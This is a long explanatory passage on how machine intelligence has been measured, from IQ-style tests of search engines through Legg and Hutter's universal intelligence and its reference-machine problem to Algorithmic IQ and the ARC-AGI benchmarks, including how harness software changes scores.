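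Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, reported interim results from a second round of tests in 2016. Google's score had risen to 47.28. Baidu's assistant Duer scored 37.2, the search engine Bing 31.98 and Apple's Siri 23.94. Google was now about eight points below the six-year-olds, although the researchers reused the children's 2014 score of 55.5 instead of testing new children.

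These scores are percentages of a maximum, so Google's 47.28 is not comparable with a human IQ of 47. Liu and Shi also gave only one set of results for each age group, with no measure of how much the children's scores varied, so some six-year-olds may have scored lower than Google.

### Seven grades of intelligence

Some press reports credited the score of 47.28 to AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Liu and colleagues did not give AlphaGo an IQ. They placed it in the third of seven grades, numbered from zero to six, on a separate scale.

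| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes in information or gives it out, but not both | None in reality |
| 1 | Exchanges no information with people | A stone |
| 2 | Exchanges information, but its knowledge is fixed | A smart refrigerator |
| 3 | Its knowledge can grow through upgrades | A home computer |
| 4 | Also shares knowledge with other systems over a network | Google Brain |
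| 5 | Also creates new knowledge | A human being |
| 6 | All its abilities approach infinity | A god |

Liu and colleagues reasoned that AlphaGo met grade three because it had improved through new versions. It did not accept challenges online, so it did not fully meet grade four. They also denied that it was creative, because it chose its moves by calculation within rules that people had set.

The grades reflect product design as well as intelligence. Connecting AlphaGo to the internet would have helped it toward a higher grade without making it better at Go. The paper defines the grade as a function of the IQ, but the conditions for each grade depend on which abilities a system has and whether it is networked. Two systems with the same IQ could therefore belong to different grades.

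### Another panel, another order

Bien's, Kwon's and Liu's groups all relied on people to choose the features and weight them. The published results of the 2014 test let us see how much the scores depend on those choices. A second panel that valued knowledge over innovation might, for example, give mastery 60 percent of the weight and innovation 20 percent, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Test taker | Mastery | Innovation | Published score | Score with the two weights swapped |
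|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-year-olds | 85% | 100% | 97 | 91 |
| 12-year-olds | 52.5% | 90% | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| Six-year-olds | 27.5% | 50% | 55.5 | 46.5 |
| Google | 67.5% | 0% | 26.5 | 53.5 |

Google now scores seven points higher than the six-year-olds, although none of the answers have changed. The three age groups stay in the same order because the older children did better in both categories.

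The weights would have to change a lot for Google to overtake the six-year-olds. If acquisition and expression keep their 10 percent each, mastery has to count for more than about 52 percent. A much smaller change would alter the order of the search engines. Baidu did better than its Chinese competitor SO on general knowledge and arithmetic, but SO could accept a spoken question, and the two tied at 23.5. Any panel that gave speech slightly more weight would have put SO ahead.

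Asking more experts would make the weights more stable but wouldn't show that they are right. The 20 psychologists were judging what matters in intelligence, and the study had no outside result, such as success at some other task, to check their judgments against. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the choice of test problems always introduces some bias, and that there is no meaningful common ranking of systems built on very different ideas of intelligence.

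### Ratings for buyers

One defense of MIQ is that product ratings have always worked this way. A magazine that reviews washing machines has to decide how much to value quiet running against low water use, and no experiment can settle that. Readers still find the ratings useful because the machines all do the same job and the reviewer has checked features that a buyer couldn't easily check in a shop. Kwon and colleagues had this use in mind, hoping MIQ would help buyers judge a device's convenience and help manufacturers set concrete targets.

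This defense works best when the separate ratings appear next to the total, so that a buyer uninterested in touchscreens can ignore that row and add up the rest. The defense also depends on comparing similar products, which fits Zadeh's 2002 remark that people handle hard-to-define concepts by restricting them to cases where a definition works. It doesn't extend to Liu and Shi's ranking, which includes both search engines and six-year-olds, because buyers don't choose between the two.

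For machines that are similar enough to compare, Wang suggests replacing the missing norm with a percentile. A system that is more intelligent than p percent of the others in the comparison has an "IQ" of p. A washing machine that beat 80 percent of the models on sale would score 80, though its score could change when new models came out. The comparison would still depend on someone's criteria. Kwon and colleagues proposed checking such criteria by rating many washing machines and seeing whether the scores matched people's judgments of how intelligent the machines were.

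## Can intelligence be defined mathematically for any agent?

Panels of experts chose the features and weights behind the scores for washing machines and search engines. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without a panel. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) starts from psychologists' definitions, such as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and condenses what they have in common into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, so it could be a program, a dog, a person or a group of machines working together. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns the phrase into an equation that gives every agent a score between 0 and 1.

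Legg and Hutter's score depends only on the agent's own performance, so a new machine doesn't change the score of an old one. They didn't score agents against a norm population, which they thought unsuitable for machines because some machines perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the average changes as technology advances.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time,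 guessing two heads is right 81 percent of the time, and an agent can learn this by keeping count of how the coins land.

Legg and Hutter don't need a separate list of goals, because the rewards define the goal. A tester can't explain a task in words to a dog or a simple program, but can reward it for doing the right thing, as animal trainers do. If an agent is rewarded for checkmate, its goal is to win at chess, and if it is rewarded for reaching an exit, its goal is to escape from a maze.

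The agent's value V in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. This total depends on how many turns are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds how to get a reward of 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1 on every turn. After 100 turns, their totals are 90 and 36. The totals are equal after 640 turns, and the explorer leads from then on.

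The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per turn, but somebody has to choose the factor. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game would have to give a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on. V then always lies between 0 and 1, and each environment's definition determines how much early rewards count.

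### Weighting environments by complexity

In the formal definition, the "wide range of environments" is every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which they justify with Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already reward people for following this rule. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which a test would mark as wrong.

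Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. An environment's K is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities of its observations and rewards.

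Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. The programs all run on one universal computer, known as the reference machine. No valid program on it is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The score is the weighted sum of the agent's values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, Σ means adding up over all environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

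Suppose there are only two environments, one with K = 2 and a weight of 1/4, and one with K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9.

A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.23

B: 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.15

A gets the higher score, although B has the better unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.5.

Legg and Hutter estimated how some familiar kinds of agent would rank. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A basic learning program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, and versions that remember more or plan further ahead would generally score higher still.

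AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It uses the weights 2^(−K) as its initial probabilities for the possible environments, updates them after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank. They suggested that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

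### Another reference machine, another order

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose that on a second reference machine the first environment has K = 5 and the second has K = 2.

A: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/4 ≈ 0.05

B: 0.5 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1/4 ≈ 0.24

B now leads by a wide margin, although both agents behave exactly as before.

The usual defense is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for an object whose K is a million bits, but it matters a great deal for the simple environments that have most of the weight. In the example, a change of only three bits in K multiplied one weight by eight and divided the other by eight.

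Legg and Hutter describe their definition as objective, but they concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expect this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine is simple.

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Hibbard proved that the choice of reference machine must be restricted in some way. For any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it half the weight and gives all the others together as little as one likes. The program "1" produces the favored environment, and the programs for the others all begin with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, the other environments share less than a thousandth of the weight. If the favored environment is chess, Deep Blue gets nearly the highest possible score, provided it wins nearly all its games.

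Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further. They stated their results for universal mixtures. A universal mixture is a weighted combination of all the environments in which every weight is positive and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights 2^(−K) on any reference machine give one such mixture. (Leike and Hutter also discounted rewards and allowed a somewhat wider class of environments than the 2007 definition.) Two of their results concern the score directly:

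- For any computable agent and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which the agent's score is less than ε below the highest score possible.
- For any agent that is optimal under one universal mixture, as AIXI is, and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture under which that agent scores at most ε, while the highest score possible is at least 1 − ε.

The first result covers even an agent that does nothing. To prove it, Leike and Hutter used an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent makes the same choices as the favored agent, but never gives any reward after the first different choice. If this environment has enough weight, copying the favored agent is the best policy unless the favored agent's expected future reward is already very low.

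To prove the second result, suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Assign 99 percent of the weight to an environment that never rewards an agent whose first move is left and always gives full reward to any other agent. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, an advantage that would rank it higher whatever the weights. So for any two deterministic agents whose expected rewards ever differ, one mixture puts the first ahead and another puts the second ahead.

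The definition is therefore objective only in a limited sense. Once everyone has agreed on a reference machine, an agent's score is a definite number that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the mathematics doesn't determine which reference machine to use, and choosing one has the same effect as choosing the weights for a washing machine's functions.

### Looking for a natural machine

One could object that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agreed that they are unnatural, but had no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One idea is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine in both directions.

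This rule may not exclude much. Someone could design a machine on which copying a favored agent is the best policy whenever that agent can still expect a reward above 0.01. Running the standard machine's programs on it takes at most seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, the favored agent and the threshold, but an agent that does nothing has a very short description. The rule also requires someone to choose the standard machine.

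In another attempt, published in 2010, Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for a stable long-run probability for each machine. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not solved the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says the choice of machine is widely seen as a main challenge even for the theory of prediction that AIXI extends. The problem is worse for agents because they don't find out what an untried action would have brought, whereas a predictor finds out the right answer after every guess. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never converge to acting optimally if the weights are chosen badly.

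*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the machine alters the guarantees on a trained predictor only by constants, though these can be large. If K differs by up to c bits between the machines, the bound multiplies the training error by up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a convention. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and use interpreters to run them on it. The convention would make intelligence scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the resulting weights were right. *Realism about the external world* (2026) is stricter and counts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. Under that standard, a ranking of two agents would almost never count, because another choice of weights could reverse it.

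### A definition that nobody can calculate

No program can calculate K for every object. Finding the shortest program that produces an object requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern that allows a shorter description. Nobody can check every possible pattern, so statisticians check many common ones. Passing those checks can't be the definition of randomness, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, a tester could estimate Υ using a sample of environments and a computable substitute for K.

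*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats the measure's incomputability as its main difficulty, but suggests that an agent's score can in principle keep improving with more computing power and data. This seems right as a reply to the incomputability problem, since many useful quantities can only be estimated. It doesn't resolve the choice of reference machine, because even a perfect estimate of Υ would apply to only one machine.

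### How much simple environments count

The weights fall so quickly that a few simple environments account for almost the entire score. A lead of 0.1 in one environment with K = 5 counts as much as scoring 1 where another agent scores 0 in each of about 100,000 environments with K = 25. Hibbard points out that a lucky early move in a simple environment can give a weaker agent a lead that a better agent can't make up in difficult ones.

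Hibbard also questions the use of Occam's razor, which favors shorter answers. The programs in this definition are questions for the agent, and longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects this use of Occam's razor, although it welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to decision making in many environments.

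Legg and Hutter answer that a complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. An environment may take a very long program to describe and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. They want the weights to give higher scores, on average, to agents that prefer simple explanations, even if this preference sometimes leads to disaster. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Anyone who answers yes gets the note. A sensible person will still say yes to the thirteenth note, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck.

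Some preference for predictable environments is hard to avoid. Hibbard describes a finite model in which no environment ever returns to an earlier state and all environments of the same size have equal weight. Every agent gets the same score in this model, because the past provides no information about the future. So equal weights can make the measure useless, but 2^(−K) isn't necessarily the best alternative. Hibbard suggests basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since numbers describe so much of the physical world. This would make the measure more realistic, but its designers would have to decide in advance what kind of world matters.

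### Reward and computing cost

The score depends on both an agent's ability and its goal. Leike and Hutter note that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. An agent that avoids reward perfectly gets the lowest score, below an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligence that pursued no goal would have no observable effects. That is a good reason to require some goal, but requiring one doesn't distinguish an incompetent agent from a highly capable one with a different goal.

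They also acknowledge that the physical universe doesn't come with rewards. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that examines the state of the world and rewards the agent. The agent must not control this system, or it could give itself the maximum reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a version of AIXI that maximizes a general utility function over whole histories instead of a sum of rewards. The function must satisfy a continuity condition, since otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an action is worth taking eventually but always worth more one step later, there is no best time to take it. This version allows many more kinds of goals, but a score based on it would depend on the chosen utility function.

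Υ also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent needs, because the environment waits for each action. Other definitions, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, make the efficient use of limited resources part of intelligence. But Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate and important quantity.

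Leike and Hutter show that, under Legg and Hutter's definition, a long enough table listing AIXI's first moves for every possible history can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be intelligent, since they care only about performance. Anyone choosing between real machines would still need to know how much they cost to run.

### Hibbard's hierarchy of environments

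Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, proposed an alternative that doesn't use weights. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, explain it as a game between a predictor, whose intelligence is being measured, and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see the other's choice. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor learns an evader if, after some finite number of rounds, it matches every later choice.

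An evader that always plays 0 is easy to learn, but a predictor can never learn an evader that has enough time to simulate it and play the opposite. Hibbard therefore ranks evaders by how quickly their running time grows as the game gets longer. Level m has a time limit based on the first m functions in a standard list, and it contains every evader whose running time eventually stays below that limit, so each level includes all the levels before it. The predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

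Suppose, as a simplified example, that the limits for the first three levels are n, n² and 2ⁿ steps in round n. A predictor that learns every evader on level 2 but fails against at least one on level 3 scores 2. With enough computing time, a predictor can reach any level by going through a numbered list of programs and copying the first one that fits the evader's choices so far. Each wrong program can cause only one wrong prediction before the predictor rejects it, so the predictor eventually settles on one that works.

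Computing power matters here, unlike for Υ, and early luck doesn't help, because a finite number of rounds never affects the result. But for the same reason, a predictor that takes a billion rounds to learn gets the same score as one that takes ten. A single failure on level 3 limits the score to 2, even if the predictor learns almost every evader on level 50. The scale is also only ordinal, so it ranks predictors without measuring how far apart they are.

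The game tests only prediction. Alexander and Hibbard suggest a general AI could be told to play it, but accept that an AI might be good at prediction and poor at other things, or the reverse. They also call Hibbard's way of measuring growth "somewhat arbitrary", because a different list of functions would give different levels. The measure is no easier to calculate than Υ. Under ordinary assumptions, no general procedure can even determine which of two predictors has the higher score.

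*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents in pairs instead of giving each one a numerical score. It treats each environment as a voter on which of the two agents is more intelligent. Because there are infinitely many voters, the winner can't be decided by simply counting a majority, so someone still has to choose a rule for deciding it.

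## Can the mathematical definitions be turned into tests?

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, so a usable test needs a finite set of tasks and a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers have tried several such tests since the late 1990s, beginning with puzzles similar to those in a human IQ test.

### Letter sequences with a calculated difficulty

In 1998 the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleague Neus Minaya-Collado described the C-test, in which the test taker has to continue a sequence of letters. In the sequence a, d, g, j, each letter is three places after the last, so the answer is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder because it alternates between two simpler ones. The first goes backward from a, wrapping around to z, and the second goes forward two letters at a time, so the answer is g.

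Psychologists find out how hard such a question is by giving it to people, but Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty from the programs that print the sequence. To avoid programs that run forever, he used the mathematician Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10, or 30. A search can abandon any program once its complexity exceeds that of the best one found so far, so the search always ends.

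Finding a program's complexity can still take a long time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than two trillion programs, even though the test's reference machine had only three memory registers.

When people took the C-test, they solved fewer sequences as the calculated complexity rose, and their results correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test. This is good evidence for the method, since the difficulty came from a calculation rather than a norm sample. But the test covers only predicting sequences. Legg and Veness object that the test taker never has to explore, because nothing it does changes what it sees next.

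### Random programs as environments

Shane Legg had defined universal intelligence with Hutter. He and Joel Veness later built an interactive test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or Algorithmic IQ. They admit that it isn't a quotient and that they chose the name because people recognize "IQ" as a measure of intelligence.

Their method avoids calculating complexity altogether. If a computer writes programs by choosing bits at random, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−10) and a particular 11-bit program half as often. Short programs therefore appear more often by themselves, and nobody has to work out the weights. Each sampled program then serves as an environment:

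1. Generate a random program in BF, a programming language with eight simple instructions such as "add one to this cell". Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol.
2. Discard the program if it never reads the agent's actions or never writes any output, or if it takes more than 1,000 steps on any turn.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of turns. On each turn, the program's first output is a reward between −100 and 100 and its second is an observation.
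4. Average the rewards, then repeat with new programs.

If V₁ to V_N are the agent's average rewards in N sampled programs, its score is

AIQ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

An agent whose average rewards in four programs are 60, 0, 30 and −10 scores 20, the mean of the four. Legg and Veness also ran every program a second time with the sign of each reward reversed. An agent that acts at random gains as much in one version as it loses in the other, so its expected score is zero.

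They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest after 100,000 turns per program.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | As Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
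| HLQ(λ) | As Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation of AIXI |

Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test works. But their expectation was partly a judgment of their own work, since Legg had helped design HLQ(λ) and Veness had helped design MC-AIXI. The order also depends on how long the agents have to learn. With fewer turns, every score fell, and MC-AIXI lost first place because its complex model is slow to learn. The other agents kept their order.

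The earlier worry that simple environments would dominate the score applies here too. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40 percent of the environments. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols not very interesting and many with 30 symbols incomprehensible. They sampled long programs more heavily and corrected for this in the average, which made the estimate more precise without changing how much the short programs counted.

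Mathematics doesn't determine which reference machine to use, so Legg and Veness made a practical choice, a machine based on the programming language BF. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols on the machine's tape and reversed the order of reward and observation. The results stayed much the same, but these were small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had tried no other language and called the result a single data point.

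### Repeating the experiment

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher in Prague, repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The four agents from Freq to HLQ(λ) scored about the same as in the original, but the values for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect on the results, contrary to what Legg and Veness had found. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and suspected that its environments might not be complex enough. Vadinský's review of the available methods, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), nevertheless called the test the most suitable candidate for practical use.

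Later results support the suspicion about complexity. Vadinský and Zeman's *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2024) compared Q-learning, the table-based method in the list above, with two methods that train neural networks. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had used to train a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. A lookup table could never learn that game, because it would need an entry for every situation. Yet all three methods reached similar maximum scores with enough training, and their scores differed only when training was short.

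So Algorithmic IQ can distinguish fast learners from slow ones among simple programs. It is less useful for telling whether a method that works in small environments also works in large ones, and a test of general intelligence needs to do that.

### A test that can stop at any moment

Testing an agent in a fixed set of environments wastes time if most of them are too easy or too hard for it. In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that adjusts to the agent. It begins with a very simple environment and a short time limit. The next environment is more complex if the agent's average reward is positive and simpler if it is negative. The time limit grows as the test continues. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any time and use the average so far, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts.

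Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended their test for people, animals and machines of any speed, so the tester doesn't need to know the subject's level in advance. Psychologists already use computerized tests that choose each question based on the previous answers, but they estimate the difficulty of the questions from the results of human test takers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe used calculated complexity as the measure of difficulty instead.

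They also restricted which environments the test could include. A random agent must earn zero reward on average, and an agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. The second condition excludes the environments that Leike and Hutter used to reverse the ranking of agents, in which one wrong choice rules out any later reward. This makes the test fairer and shorter, but it gives agents no credit for avoiding irreversible mistakes, which do occur in the real world.

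### People against a lookup table

A project at the Technical University of Valencia built prototypes of the test. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) applied the idea to Q-learning. The group then gave the same tasks to people. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), Javier Insa Cabrera explained that the comparison was meant to check whether the measured difference between humans and the program would match the real difference in intelligence.

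In the tasks Legg and Veness describe, each environment had three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed, randomly chosen path, and the subject had to find the rewards and avoid the punishments. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, an ordinary file compression program. People did no better on these tasks than Q-learning.

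The test failed by the thesis's own standard, because Q-learning can fill in a table of rewards but can't read the test's instructions or design a test. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns caused the failure, since algorithms handle such patterns well compared with people. A program can quickly fill in a table for just nine states, whereas a person has to remember the same information. People also can't use what they know about objects, causes or other people, because the environments contain none of these.

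The result could be a correct reading of the definition, since Legg and Hutter had suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. In that case, the definition measures something quite far from what most people mean by intelligence. Or the prototype's environments may have been a poor sample of what the definition covers. A single experiment with such small environments can't show which explanation is right, but either way, treating people and machines identically in a test doesn't guarantee that it compares their intelligence.

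### Efficiency instead of skill

The AI researcher François Chollet took a different approach in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some of the weights, his formula averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

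(skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information a system has about the task before it starts, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of a solution that the training examples don't reveal. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 20 units of priors, but the first needs 30 units of experience and the second needs 480. The first scores 0.5/50, or 0.01, and the second scores 0.5/500, or 0.001, so the first is ten times as efficient.

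Legg and Hutter accept the giant table of AIXI's moves as intelligent. Under Chollet's definition, however, all those moves count as priors, which makes the denominator enormous and the score low. His definition still has the same calculation problem as theirs, because it also measures information by the length of the shortest program.

Chollet also rejected testing systems across all possible environments. He thought test designers should compare systems on tasks within the human range and state which priors the test assumes. For his own test, he chose a few kinds of knowledge that developmental psychologists find in young children, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things act with goals, and that small collections can be counted. He then wrote the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that should require no other prior knowledge.

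In an ARC puzzle, the test taker has to "deduce a hidden rule and then apply it to a new grid", as Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* puts it. A few pairs of colored grids illustrate the rule. For example, the second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with every closed outline filled with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much.

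### ARC-AGI-2 and the cost of an answer

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests under the name ARC-AGI. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind, all of which people can solve without training. The test taker gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right. The score is the percentage of test grids solved.

The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen placed first in the results published on December 4, 2026, with 91.25 percent, and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

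These scores are percentages of puzzles solved, and nobody divides them by priors and experience. The foundation instead limits the computing power competitors can use, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one competition entry, given twelve hours on four graphics processors, reached 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, which ranks entries before the final private evaluation. Several copies of a language model each wrote a program that might transform the grids correctly, tested it on the examples and revised it.

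Frieder's system was built on a language model with 176 billion parameters, which had been trained on a huge amount of text and code before it was given any puzzles. That training doesn't count toward the limits on computing power. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. It solved fewer than half as many puzzles, but it started with far less knowledge, so it might well be the more intelligent of the two by Chollet's formula. We can't tell from the leaderboard, because nobody has measured what knowledge either model started with.

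### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It gets no rules and no stated goal, so it has to experiment to find out what counts as winning. This restores the exploration that the C-test lacked.

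The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first played it. An agent gets 100 percent if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than people needed, and it can lose credit for taking more. This measure is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles is, because each action an agent takes to explore is part of its experience. The score still leaves out the agent's training before the test.

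The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent by July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for a newer model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its notes. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

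Scores published by December show the same effect in other models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the standard harness and by 2.5 points with an adapter. Other teams had noticed the problem during the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Zeng and colleagues went further and made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games in the official evaluation and 95.35 percent with this method. Part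 of the gain came from using more reasoning effort to replay games that had gone badly, then keeping the better score.

There is a reasonable case for each harness. A person who plays one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a model that loses its reasoning between moves is at an odd disadvantage. But each company builds its own adapter, while the standard harness lets the foundation test models under the same conditions. In both cases the score measures a model together with its software. The adapter score is more useful for finding out what a model can achieve, and the standard score is better for comparing models.

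The near-perfect scores also show that the test has a ceiling. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, but a score that stops at 100 percent can't show how much better than people a model is.

### Measuring the tasks

ARC-AGI, like most benchmarks, gives each task about the same weight, so ten near-copies of one task count ten times as much as a single task of a different kind. In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (December 2025), Pereyda and Holder try to correct this by measuring the tasks before they score the agents. Their quotient has the same initials as Legg and Veness's, but the method is different.

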